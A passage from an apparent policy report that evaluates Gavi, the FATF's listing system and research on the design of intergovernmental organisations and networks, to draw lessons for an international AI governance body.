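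Other researchers have found smaller effects. Dykstra and colleagues compared countries just above and just below the income limit and found no significant gain for four of five vaccines. Jaupart and colleagues attribute this to the small number of countries near the limit. When they applied their own method to similar groups, the effect was about half as large as in their main results but still significant. In *Effective Foreign Aid*, Shastry and Tortorice (2021) compared vaccines and countries that Gavi began supporting at different times, and found that support raised coverage by 3 points on average and reduced child deaths from related causes. Gavi very probably raised vaccination rates, by between 3 and 12 points depending on the vaccine and the method.

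The gains also seem to last. *Evaluating Country Performance After Transitioning From Gavi Assistance* compared each country that had outgrown Gavi's support with a weighted combination of other countries that had followed a similar path. Most did as well as expected or better, according to the Immunization Economics summary *Most countries successfully maintained or further improved key outcomes*. Countries whose coverage was unstable or falling before they left were at greater risk.

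### Money or structure

Vaccination had stalled when governments and UN agencies were in charge on their own, but Gavi brought new money as well as an unusual board, so the later gains may not be due to the board. All these studies compare countries that had Gavi's support with countries that did not. None compares Gavi with a UN agency that spent the same money on the same vaccines, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the structure.

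The limited evidence suggests that Gavi's effect came mainly from its money rather than its board's design. Jaupart and colleagues found that Gavi's effect grew between 2000 and 2015 as it paid out more, while the effect of each dollar seems to have fallen, probably because Gavi moved to newer and more expensive vaccines. If the board's design had been the main cause, one might expect the effect per dollar to have grown as the board gained experience.

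(Their estimate that Gavi saved a child's life for US$118 is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They broadly agree with Gavi that it had saved about 9 million lives. At US$118 each, those lives would have cost about US$1.1 billion, less than Gavi paid out in 2015 alone.)

The structure may still have helped to raise the money. The Gates Foundation and donor governments might have given less if they had no seat on the board. Donors might also trust independent reviewers more than officials who answer to the applicants. These are reasonable guesses, but no study of Gavi has tested them.

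The American government's withdrawal of support shows how much Gavi depends on its donors. Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said that the United States used to cover 13% of Gavi's costs and that its withdrawal meant a loss of about US$1.58 billion over five years (Webster, 2026, *Call for Gulf to fill US void in support for childhood vaccines*). Gavi has already scaled back some of its work. The loss may be smaller, since the United States has announced the release of US$600 million for the 2025 and 2026 budget years.

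In July 2026 the board nevertheless kept its goal of vaccinating 500 million children between 2026 and 2030, and extended an arrangement that lets Gavi draw up to €500 million in advance, backed by donors' pledges. Capital FM's *Gavi Doubles Down on Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* reports that in the previous five years Gavi missed its targets for reaching children who had received no vaccines. If Gavi's results depend mainly on money, the new targets look optimistic.

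### The FATF's rules and peer reviews

The G7 created the FATF in 1989 with 16 members to fight the laundering of drug money. Unlike Gavi, it does not provide vaccines or grants. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations for national laws and bank supervision, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it added terrorist financing to its work. By 2022 it had 39 members and a staff of 65 (Zerden, 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*). Nine regional bodies extend its rules to more than 200 economies, most of which have no seat in the FATF.

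The FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) creates no legal rights or obligations. The plenary of members meets at least three times a year and decides by consensus. It appoints a president, who serves for two years and directs the staff. The OECD provides the secretariat at its headquarters in Paris, and members fund it through a fixed fee and a variable one. This formal structure resembles that of the original GPAI, which also had an OECD secretariat and no treaty. But the FATF agreed on a set of rules within a year of its founding, and its members promise to let others check whether they comply.

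They do this through "mutual evaluations". Experts from other member governments assess a country on two scales, one for whether its laws match each of the 40 recommendations and one for whether the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes. The process is slow. Assessors visited Canada in November 2025, according to FATF (2026), and the plenary adopted their report the following June. In October 2026 the plenary adopted the evaluation of the United States.

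### How a country gets on a list

Poor marks can lead to a public listing. The procedure, which FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes, has these steps:

1. **Referral.** A country qualifies for review if it fails on 20 or more recommendations, on three or more of six essential ones, or badly enough on the outcomes. The FATF also reviews countries that refuse evaluation, and members can nominate others.
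2. **Selection.** Since a change of criteria in 2024, the FATF has given priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above US$10 billion. It passes over the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk.
3. **Observation.** The country normally has a year to improve before the FATF names it. The least developed countries may get two.
4. **Action plan.** If progress is too slow, the FATF draws up a plan with the government, which must commit itself at a high political level. Officials from the region review its progress, and the government can meet them to discuss their analysis.
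5. **Publication.** After each plenary, the FATF publishes two lists. The "grey list" names countries that are carrying out a plan. The "black list" names those with the most serious failings.
6. **Removal.** A country comes off the grey list after it completes the plan and inspectors confirm this on a visit.

The FATF's grey list had 22 jurisdictions in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). In June, Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina replaced Namibia and Algeria (US Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). In October, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, leaving 18. The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

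None of these 21 is itself a member of the FATF, though Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is. This helps to explain how the FATF can publish damaging judgements even though it needs consensus. Most governments on its lists have no vote in its decisions, whereas any government in the IPCC can object to a sentence it dislikes.

FATF members can also be listed. Turkey, for example, was on the grey list in 2022. Russia, whose membership the FATF suspended in 2023, has been on neither the grey list nor the black list. Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026) reports that Ukraine has argued for putting Russia on the black list. A consensus rule would let Russia's partners in the FATF block that, though this may not be why Russia is unlisted.

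### Why banks matter

The FATF cannot fine anyone, and a grey listing does not require banks to do anything. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) advises American banks that they need not apply extra checks to every customer with a link to a listed country. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures only against the worst cases on its black list.

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse argued that banks enforce the lists anyway. National laws require banks to examine risky customers more closely, and regulators punish banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, paid US$1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. But the laws do not define a risky country, so banks use the FATF's list in their risk-scoring models. Customers in a listed country then face slower and more expensive payments,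 and some foreign banks close their accounts. Local banks lose business and press their own government to pass the laws that will get the country off the list.

The lists also affect official rules. According to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), the EU and the UK use them for their own purposes, which complicates banks' decisions about extra checks.

### Did listed countries change their laws faster?

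Morse studied laws that make it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 countries had strong ones in 2009, the year before the FATF began its present system of lists, and more than 100 did about six years later. She estimated that the chance of a country having adopted such a law after 60 months was about 25% if it was unlisted and almost 100% if it was listed. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt a strong law, and they did so fastest where cross-border banking mattered most. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF had not listed, were slower than some listed countries.

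In 2009 none of the countries that the FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed, so the listed countries did not have a head start. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of publicity. A grey-listed government has already promised to reform, and its action plan sets out which laws to pass. Some of the difference may come from the promise, the plan and the expert advice. The comparison does show that the procedure as a whole speeds up legislation, which is still an impressive result for a body without a treaty.

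It is less certain whether banks are the reason. Morse reported in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks moved money away from listed states. Case-Ruchala and Nance re-ran her analysis in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* (2020) and noticed that missing data had reduced the sample from 47 listed countries to 10. When they dropped the control variables and included all 47, the effect on bank lending and deposits disappeared. They also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds.

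Their paper is a draft, and its test is crude because it leaves out the controls. Total lending could also stay the same while payments became slower and more expensive. And governments may act because they fear losing foreign money, even if little would leave. Case-Ruchala and Nance mention other explanations, such as embarrassment in front of other governments and the influence of professionals who specialise in these rules. If these matter more than banks do, an AI body would have less need for a powerful industry to back up its lists.

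### Formal compliance and unfair lists

The FATF counts 112 countries and territories that it had named by October 2024, of which 85 had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency.

Critics reply that passing a law is easier than getting firms to follow it. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files such as the Panama Papers show banks and law firms routinely breaking the rules. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers properly, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst.

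In Tallberg and colleagues' terms, the FATF has a large measured outcome and an unknown impact. Zerden points out that Morse does not test whether the lists reduce illicit money flows, as Morse acknowledges. In her talk, Morse said that terrorist attacks decline after countries adopt strong laws, but that this is only a correlation, and that there is hardly any good data on money laundering. The FATF added outcome ratings to its evaluations to get beyond formal compliance, and the ratings have been poor. The FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of the ratings for the world's least developed countries were at the lowest level, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

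The other complaint is that poor countries bear the burden of rules written by rich ones. Al Jarani, writing in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, argues that developing countries cannot spare the resources to follow the rules but cannot risk being listed. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands were the only jurisdictions from the Global North on the grey list in 2025. The United States has the world's largest financial system and well-known gaps in its rules on trusts and property, but it has never been on either list.

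Morse also describes harm to ordinary people. As international banks withdrew from places they considered risky, some Caribbean countries were left with a single bank connecting them to the rest of the world, and for a while Vanuatu had none. Other banking rules and low profits also contributed, so the FATF is only partly responsible.

There is evidence against the charge of simple favouritism. Morse counted at least 18 official American allies that had been on the grey list. The European Commission tried and failed to publish a similar list in 2019, which suggests that governments and banks trust the FATF's procedure more than the judgement of one powerful bloc.

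The FATF has also responded to its critics. FATF (2024) expected its new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next round of evaluations, and in October 2026 members agreed to introduce tailored assessments for these countries (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026). These changes make the system fairer to poor countries but don't give them a vote.

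### The five questions

| Question | Gavi | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A board of governments, UN agencies, a foundation, companies, civil society and independent members | A plenary of member governments and two regional organisations, by consensus |
| Can a member be bound against its will? | No, but countries that want support must accept its conditions | Not legally, but the FATF can list countries that object, including non-members |
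| Who directs the staff? | A chief executive under the board | The president, on directions from the plenary |
| Who pays? | Donor governments and the Gates Foundation, voluntarily; recipients pay part of the cost of vaccines | Members, on a scale based on the OECD's |
| Who besides governments has a seat by right? | All the non-government groups on the board | International and regional bodies, as observers or associates; the private sector is only consulted |

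### What an AI body could obtain

Gavi's results seem to come from paying for a product that already worked. An AI body could do something similar by buying computing time for poorer countries or paying for tests of AI systems in their languages. WAICO's planned platform for matching countries with suppliers would be a step towards this. But judging by the American share of its costs, Gavi has a five-year budget of about US$12 billion, some 350 times the upper figure that Wyckoff recommended for an AI body. Also, no AI safety product has a record like the measles vaccine's. Jaupart and colleagues warn that vaccines are a special case and that Gavi may not be a template for other fields.

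The FATF's method costs far less. Its most useful feature seems to be a credible public assessment that has consequences for the country concerned, whether from banks, other governments or fear of both. Members of the safety institutes' network could start with the assessment alone, by evaluating one another's testing against the guidance they published in July 2026 and publishing the results. They would need to agree to this, and so far they have made no such commitment.

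Consequences for countries that supervise AI poorly would be harder to arrange. Banks use the FATF's lists because regulators fine them for dealing carelessly with risky customers. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could have a similar role in AI, but only if governments first made them answerable for checking where their products go and how well those countries supervise AI. The certification scheme that Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed would apply similar pressure through trade restrictions. Such a system would also take time to build. The FATF published its first list eleven years after its founding, abandoned that system after complaints from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and settled on the present one only in 2010.

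The greatest difficulty with using FATF-style lists for AI is that they put the most pressure on countries that depend on others. The governments of the Philippines and Kenya, for example, have to worry about what banks in New York and London think of them. In AI, other countries depend on the United States and China, so a list would put little pressure on either. If both belonged to a body that decided by consensus, they could probably keep themselves off its list. A list might still be useful for the narrower purpose of discouraging developers from moving to countries with weak rules, which is close to what the FATF does when it lists small financial centres.

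## What studies of intergovernmental organisations found

Gavi and the FATF are single cases, and each has peculiarities that could explain its record. Political scientists have compared dozens of intergovernmental organisations to find features associated with good results. None of these studies includes an AI body, but they are the closest available thing to statistical evidence on whether voting rules, staff powers or outside partners make a difference.

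In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Lall asked why organisations with similar members, mandates and budgets get such different results. Lall blames governments, whereas earlier scholars tended to blame staff, who might use their freedom to pursue bigger budgets or their own agendas. Governments set up an organisation to pursue a shared aim, but once it exists, each has reasons to use it for itself. For instance, a government may want to end world hunger but still oppose a food programme that would reduce its farmers' exports. If Lall is right, organisations should do better when they have policy autonomy, meaning that their staff can set priorities and act on them without member states steering each step.

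### Scoring 53 organisations

Lall's performance scores come from donor governments' ratings. Britain and Australia each rated 41 of the organisations on six points: results, contribution to international goals, attention to cost, financial management, openness and strategic management. The Netherlands rated 31 organisations, Sweden 23 and Denmark 17. Lall merged each donor's ratings into one index, except for Denmark, which gave only one overall score. The method was principal component analysis, which weights several measures to capture as much of their variation as possible in a single index. On average the index captured 62% of the variation, so organisations that did well on one point tended to do well on the others. The main results use each donor's scores separately and also an average of all five on a scale from 0 to 1.

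The measure of autonomy came from a survey of the heads of all 53 organisations, which Lall ran between September 2013 and January 2015, and from their financial statements. It adds up six items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Staff propose new policies or draft rules | 1 if yes, 0 if no |
| Staff draft the annual budget | 1 if yes, 0 if no |
| Staff prepare the governing body's agenda | 1 if yes, 0 if no |
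| How the governing body usually decides | 1 for majority voting, 0.5 for a larger majority, 0 for unanimity |
| Money from companies, foundations and other non-state donors | 0 to 1, by share of contributions |
| Money the organisation earns itself | 0 to 1, by share of income |

Lall then scored the same six items again from the organisations' charters and rules of procedure. The two scores differed by at least a point after rounding in almost four-fifths of the organisations, and the correlation between them was only 0.35. Lall calls this correlation statistically insignificant, which looks like a mistake, because with 53 organisations one that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. Formal rules are related to how an organisation works, but they are a poor guide to it.

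### What autonomy was worth

Suppose two organisations are the same age, have the same number of staff and both have field offices. In one, the staff draft the budget and prepare the agenda, while in the other governments do both. The first scores two points higher for autonomy. Lall estimates that each point goes with a donor rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, so the first organisation's rating should be about 0.22 higher. The true gap could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.35.

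If the two organisations differed by two points in autonomy on paper but not in practice, the expected gap in their ratings would be less than 0.04, which could easily be chance. Autonomy in practice, together with size, age and field offices, accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings, while autonomy on paper accounted for 3%.

The link with autonomy in practice appeared in each of the five donors' ratings except Denmark's, which covered the fewest organisations. It also held when Lall controlled for an organisation's subject area and the dominance of its most powerful member, and when Lall excluded the seven bodies that were public-private partnerships or international non-governmental organisations.

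Lall argues that organisations get their autonomy from sources other than their charters. One is technically complex work, which governments find hard to second-guess. Organisations whose staff did their own research in support of policy scored 0.69 points higher on autonomy.

The other is what Lall calls institutionalised alliances, working partnerships with actors above and below the state, such as charities, companies and other international organisations. These partners can lobby governments at home, publicise interference and supply money that governments do not control. Lall scored alliances from 0 to 4 by how many partnerships involved real work, how far the partners shared the organisation's region and subject, and whether their combined spending was more than ten times the organisation's.

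Each additional point on this scale was associated with 0.24 more points of autonomy. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would therefore add nearly one point of autonomy, which is associated with a rating about 0.1 higher. The gain is useful but modest, and a small part of it arises from how autonomy is measured, because the score already counts money from non-state donors.

*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) extends the data to 54 institutions and keeps most of the argument. It replaces technical complexity with the broader idea of tasks that governments find hard to monitor. It also adds matched comparisons of food and health bodies, including one of Gavi with the World Health Organization, UNAIDS and the Global Fund.

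### Two food agencies with similar charters

Lall's 2017 article compares two UN agencies in the most depth, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). Both have nearly every state as a member, about 4,000 staff and a mandate to reduce hunger. Their charters let staff write the budget and set the agenda, and allow majority voting. Yet among the 50 organisations that Britain and Australia rated between them, the WFP had the eighth-highest average rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

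In practice, committees of governments write the FAO's programme and most of its agenda. Its governing bodies nearly always decide by consensus, even where the constitution requires a vote. In the FAO's early decades, large food exporters led by the United States blocked plans for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. From 1980, rich countries delayed or withheld contributions when they disliked developing countries' demands.

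Staff at the World Food Programme write nearly all the proposals that its board considers, and the board usually approves them unchanged. During the Cold War, the staff pushed through projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies despite informal opposition from the United States, the programme's largest donor.

| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships that were only symbolic | 58% | None |
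| Partners' spending compared with the agency's own | 7 times | 82 times |
| Senior managers with a relevant advanced qualification | One | More than half |
| Contributions from non-state donors | 12% | 15% |
| Administration as a share of spending | About 20% | 7% |

The WFP works with some 1,250 non-governmental organisations, which hand out much of the food. The United States had long opposed buying food near the countries that needed it, because the old system gave American farmers an outlet for their surplus. One WFP official told Lall that lobbying by charities such as CARE and Save the Children had been instrumental in changing this policy.

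Surprisingly, the table shows that non-state donors supplied similar shares of the two agencies' funding, so the difference in autonomy must have come mostly from who wrote the proposals and how the boards voted. Formal rules also seem to have mattered more than Lall's statistics suggest. In most of the Cold War cases, the United States refrained from blocking consensus because it expected to lose a majority vote. The majority-voting rule had this effect because other governments were prepared to use it, whereas the FAO's members were not. WAICO's treaty also allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, and the effect of that rule will depend on whether members ever call one.

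The comparison is not quite fair to the FAO. Lall judges the WFP by the food it delivers, which is an output, and the FAO partly by the number of undernourished people in the world, which is an impact that no agency controls. The WFP's administrative share may also be low because buying and shipping food costs far more than running the offices that arrange it, while much of the FAO's work is gathering data and giving advice. An agency with a concrete, countable task would probably look better to donors even if its staff had no more freedom.

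### A working partner or a seat on the board

Lall's alliance score measures shared work, shared aims and resources, not seats or votes, so the findings on alliances do not by themselves support giving companies, charities and academics a formal role in AI bodies. The FAO had many partners who did little more than lend their names, and they gave it no protection. An AI body that appointed a large advisory forum, as the European Commission has done, would gain nothing on Lall's scale unless the forum's members also did some of the body's work.

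The resource condition is hard for AI governance bodies to meet with partners that share their aims. Large AI developers have more money than any of these bodies, but a body that evaluates or restricts their products can't count on them to share its aims. Universities and campaign groups are more likely to share those aims but much less likely to outspend governments. The WFP did not face this choice because its partners had large budgets and food aid was one of their purposes. The closest equivalent for an AI body might be outside testing organisations and charitable foundations, which could carry out evaluations the body had designed and would have a reason to object if a government tried to stop the work.

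It is also unclear why the alliances help. Lall treats them mainly as protection from governments, but admits that they could improve performance directly by filling gaps in an organisation's capacity. The WFP may do well simply because 1,250 organisations deliver its food. Either explanation gives founders a reason to seek working partners, but only the first implies that those partners would help protect the organisation from governments.

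### Voting rules and the number of decisions

Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, tested whether formal access for non-state actors helps an organisation take more decisions. They counted the decisions that the main governing bodies of 30 organisations took each year from 1980 to 2011. Because raw totals would mostly reflect the size of each organisation's mandate, they compared each one with its own past. In their long-term index, a score of 1 means that a body took as many decisions as its historical average. A short-term version compares it with the previous three years instead.

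They then looked at scores for three features of the formal rules: majority voting, the authority that governments hand to staff or courts, and the access they give to non-state actors. An increase in the majority voting score from 0.12 (the sample's lower quartile) to 0.37 (its upper quartile) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index, but with no clear short-term gain. Handing over more authority was associated with fewer decisions, and access for non-state actors had no reliable effect by itself.

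Access did have an effect in combination with voting rules. Sommerer and colleagues' long-term coefficients imply that moving from fairly closed to fairly open lowers the index by about 0.10 in an organisation at the lower quartile for majority voting and raises it by about 0.06 in one at the upper quartile. The effect is zero at a voting score of about 0.28. Their explanation is that outsiders bring information and expertise, but under consensus any single government can reject their contribution, and the consultation still takes time.

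The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, opened up to non-state actors in 1997, and its decision-making slowed. It sped up again after governments extended majority voting in 2000. This sequence could have many causes. The estimates for the whole sample are also uncertain, and the advantage of majority voting disappears in some alternative calculations.

The original GPAI had the combination that Sommerer and colleagues found productive, but the merger replaced majority voting with consensus. If their finding applies to AI bodies, consulting more outsiders will not speed up the merged body's decisions.

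The productive combination does not guarantee good ratings, however. According to Sommerer and colleagues, UNESCO has relatively wide access and a good deal of majority voting, while the International Labour Organization (ILO) has wide access but little majority voting. Lall names both among the weak performers. Unions and employers vote alongside governments in the ILO, which makes it one of the most multi-stakeholder organisations in the UN system.

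The two studies measured different things, so their findings need not conflict. Staff authority goes with fewer decisions in one and better ratings in the other. If a capable staff handles matters that governments used to argue over, governments may pass fewer resolutions while the organisation does more. Sommerer and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, in which staff or courts take over final decisions, and did not find that this happened. But they scored authority as described in the rules, which they acknowledge governments sometimes ignore, and on that measure the FAO and the WFP would look much alike.

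### Boards, staff numbers and survival

Federo and Saz-Carranza (2018), in *A configurational analysis of board involvement in intergovernmental organizations*, compared the boards through which governments supervise 16 such organisations. They used qualitative comparative analysis to identify combinations of features that regularly occur with a good or bad result, instead of estimating the effect of each feature separately. Organisations with either very active or fairly inactive boards had effective strategies, while those in between did worse. Federo and Saz-Carranza argue that the right level of board activity depends on how complex the organisation is.

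A follow-up study, *A typology of board design for highly effective monitoring in intergovernmental organizations* (2020), examined how well boards monitor staff at 13 UN organisations. According to Esade's summary for managers, *United Nations intergovernmental organisations*, organisations with a narrow task need few governments on the board, while those with a wide remit and conflicting interests need more. Large boards usually need an executive committee or a board secretary to function. WAICO's all-member Council has no executive committee, and this evidence suggests it would benefit from one.

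These suggestions are sensible but thinly supported. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and the larger study covered 16 organisations, so most combinations will have one example or none. A finding that both busy and quiet boards work well is also hard to disprove unless someone can say beforehand which kind an organisation needs.

The number of staff seems to matter less than the staff's freedom to act. In Lall's data, organisations with more staff did not get better ratings after accounting for autonomy. The Private Infrastructure Development Group, which has fewer than fifty staff and nine member states, was among the best performers. In some of their calculations, Sommerer and colleagues found signs that organisations took more decisions over the long run as their staff grew. An AI body with a small secretariat therefore need not perform poorly, but neither study shows whether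 having few staff makes an organisation easier to close.

The newest work on survival relies on expert opinion. *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs' Ability to Deal with Challenges*, a 2026 conference paper by Verhaegen, Dijkstra and Sommerer, reports a survey of 763 experts in August and September 2025, when the United States was leaving organisations and cutting their budgets. The experts compared pairs of fictional organisations whose features were varied at random, and judged how likely each was to survive and keep doing its job. They gave most weight to whether member states complied with the rules. They thought a quick reaction mattered most in a funding crisis, and that the best remedy for deadlock was leaders who could start policies on their own initiative.

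That last judgement fits Lall's argument but gives it limited support, since the experts may know the same literature, and a random design shows only what they believe about invented organisations.

### Why the ratings and the designs are hard to untangle

Lall's scores may reflect donors' interests. Lall defends them on the grounds that the five governments broadly agree with one another and with MOPAN's surveys, which include the views of people in developing countries. But the agreement is only moderate and partly reflects shared sources, and all five governments are rich donors that could share a bias.

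Perceptions of performance may also favour autonomous organisations, which Lall's theory predicts will perform better. In a conference abstract, Federo reports that the power of an organisation's board made no difference to its actual performance, but that organisations with weaker boards had better reputations. If that is right, some of the apparent benefit of autonomy could be to reputation rather than performance. Donors may take a confident staff and a quiet board as signs that an organisation is performing well.

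Good performance could also lead to autonomy. Governments may leave a successful organisation alone and intervene in a failing one, and Lall surveyed autonomy after the donors had made their ratings. To deal with this, Lall used only the part of autonomy that technical complexity predicts, reasoning that governments do not make an organisation's work more technical as a reward, and the link between autonomy and ratings remained. However, the method assumes that technical work improves ratings only by protecting staff from governments. One of Lall's two measures of complexity is the share of senior managers with an advanced qualification in their field, and well-qualified managers might run an organisation better. Lall accepts that the assumption can't be tested.

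Members choose their organisation's design, so better results under one design may not be caused by it. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found that the mix of democracies and autocracies among an organisation's members is related to its design, but only in organisations with a broad remit. Members who cooperate easily may choose bolder rules, and would have got better results under any rules. Sommerer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same organisations over time, but governments may still introduce majority voting when they already agree more.

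Lall argues that interference by governments is the larger problem on average, but this does not rule out the older fear that some staffs abuse their freedom. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) examines cases in the UN where officials departed from what governments wanted.

These studies do not classify organisations as blended bodies or networks, which is their biggest gap for choosing between the two. Classifying them would be difficult, because the same organisation can be accurately described in more than one way. *Management and Governance of Intergovernmental Organizations*, by Federo, Saz-Carranza and Esteve, draws NATO both as a chain of command from the member states to the secretary general and as a network in which the secretary general is a broker with no authority over the members, and both diagrams are accurate. Lall's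 seven partnerships and non-governmental bodies would be natural candidates for a separate group, but Lall removed them as a check and did not compare them with the rest, and seven would have been too few for a comparison.

Sommerer and colleagues also reported the closest thing to a test of blending. An organisation with a strong centre and wide access for outsiders resembles a blended body, and they found that giving authority to the centre did less harm to decision-making where access was wider. Their long-term coefficients imply that the harm becomes a benefit at an access score of about 0.80, above the sample's upper quartile of 0.74, so only the most open organisations gained from a stronger centre. The short-term coefficients put that point above 1. All 30 organisations were intergovernmental, so the study has no network without a centre for comparison.

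## What studies of networks and partnerships found

The studies of intergovernmental organisations included no networks without a centre to compare with the rest, but studies of local public services did. Researchers have examined whether independent clinics, charities and police departments get better results when one of them, or a separate office, coordinates the others. These settings are very different from AI governance.

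### Mental health care in four American cities

Much of this research starts from Keith Provan and Brinton Milward's *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (1995). They compared the agencies that cared for people with severe mental illness in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. These patients may need housing, medication and therapy, and one agency rarely supplies all three. They judged each city's system by how its clients were doing, as reported by samples of clients, their families and their case managers.

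The researchers expected clients to do better where agencies worked together more closely. A network is dense if most members deal directly with most others, and centralised if the links run through one member. Outcomes were better in centralised networks, and best in Providence, where a single core agency coordinated care. Dense networks without a core agency did worse.

Providence also had stable arrangements, plenty of money and direct state control of its funding, while some of the other systems were funded through a local funding authority. Akron's system was also well funded but did less well, and it had recently been reorganised. Provan and Milward concluded that central coordination, direct outside control and stability all helped, and that money was not enough by itself. Four cities are too few to separate these explanations, especially when the best performer had all of these advantages.

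Jörg Raab of Tilburg University later repeated the study, adding four similar networks in the Netherlands. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness*, a notice of Raab's talk, the main findings held for all eight networks.

### Crime prevention in the Netherlands

Raab, Mannak and Cambré (2015), in *Combining structure, governance, and context*, studied a larger sample of 39 Dutch Safety Houses, local networks that bring together people from security, health care and social services to deal with problems such as youth crime and addiction. They examined ten in depth and interviewed the managers of the other 29. They then looked for combinations of features associated with success, using the same family of methods as the research on boards of intergovernmental organisations.

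All the effective networks were centrally integrated, with most contacts running through a centre, and all were very stable and at least three years old. They also had either considerable resources or a network administrative organisation, the separate office that Provan and Kenis describe. Either one could apparently make up for the lack of the other.

Being at the centre of a network's contacts does not give an organisation authority over the others, so the result is clearer evidence for coordination than for command. The method also reduces each feature to yes or no, and it shows which features accompany success but not whether they cause it. The cause could run the other way, since a network that works well is more likely to survive for three years and to attract money. For most of the sample, the evidence came from managers, who have a stake in their network's reputation.

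The Safety Houses still exist, under a slightly longer name. In *Care and Safety Houses*, Andreeva and Hartgers (2025) count 31 in the Netherlands and three more in its overseas territories, and describe them as a cornerstone of Dutch efforts against violent extremism.

### Trust, size and agreement on goals

In 2008 Provan and Kenis predicted when each way of running a network would work best:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for skills at network level |
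|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Network administrative organisation | Moderate; members monitor the office | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

Trust here means that members are willing to make themselves vulnerable because they expect others to behave well. Under shared governance, nobody stands above the members to settle disputes, so most of them have to trust most of the others. A network led by one organisation needs less trust, because each member mainly deals with the leader. Members who set up a separate office to run the network have to supervise it together, which takes more trust than following a leader.

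Members can trust one another and still want different things, so agreement on goals has its own column. If members agree on little, a lead organisation can decide matters they could not settle themselves. Provan and Kenis expect this to hold a network together for a while but doubt it will last, and they see little point in having a network if members agree on almost nothing.

The skills column covers skills for work that the network has to do as a whole, such as monitoring quality, resolving conflicts or applying for grants. The network needs more of these skills when members' tasks depend heavily on one another, and individual members may not have them.

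The American and Dutch studies fit the general idea that a centre helps, but they hardly test these predictions because they examined money, stability and the pattern of contacts, none of which is in the table. The Dutch finding that a separate office matters most when money is short adds to the theory.

Direct tests of Provan and Kenis's theory are rare. *Modes of network governance revisited* covers 184 empirical studies published up to early 2023, and only six considered all four factors. Some predictions received partial support. One study in a developing country partly contradicted the prediction for lead organisations, which its author attributed to members' dependence on others for resources. The review, which Kenis co-wrote, concludes that all eight of the theory's formal propositions remain unverified.

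Among the 47 studies that examined effectiveness, networks with a centre performed better more often. But researchers have mostly studied networks that have one. Of the studies that looked at a single form, 85 covered a lead organisation or a separate office, and 21 of those examined effectiveness. Only 12 covered shared governance, and three of those examined effectiveness, which is too few to show whether it works well or badly. More than four-fifths of all the studies were case studies, and about three-quarters observed their networks at one point in time.

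Some newer results go against centralisation. *Network Effectiveness in Context*, a study of networks that try to raise pupils' achievement, identifies three combinations of features that went with success, two of which included decentralised governance. One of these two applied to larger networks with fewer resources, where Provan and Kenis's predictions and the Dutch results would favour a separate office. The networks' ideas about how to improve schools also mattered. The larger, poorer networks succeeded by concentrating on learning rather than trying to align whole systems.

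*What Determines the Effectiveness of Neighborhood Governance Networks?*, a conference paper, found no support for the idea that centralisation has a positive effect. *Exploring the Determinants of Network Effectiveness* covers 22 neighbourhood networks in Beijing, each with public, business and civic members, and describes different combinations of conditions that worked equally well. Centralisation may therefore be one of several ways to make a network effective.

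Provan and Kenis also expected networks that last to move from shared to more centralised governance, and seldom back. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, for example, began as an informal network, then had a lead organisation and later a separate office, according to a study in the 2023 review. The safety institutes' network has taken a similar first step by making Britain its coordinator. But the review also covers a set of organisations dealing with rising sea levels that began with a central group and became more decentralised.

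### What became of the Johannesburg partnerships

International partnerships are closer to AI governance, because their members come from several countries and no government has authority over all of them. At the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg in 2002, governments, companies and charities launched partnerships to carry out goals that treaties had not achieved. More than 340 eventually registered with the UN. Philipp Pattberg, Frank Biermann and colleagues built a database of them to compare what they had promised with what they did.

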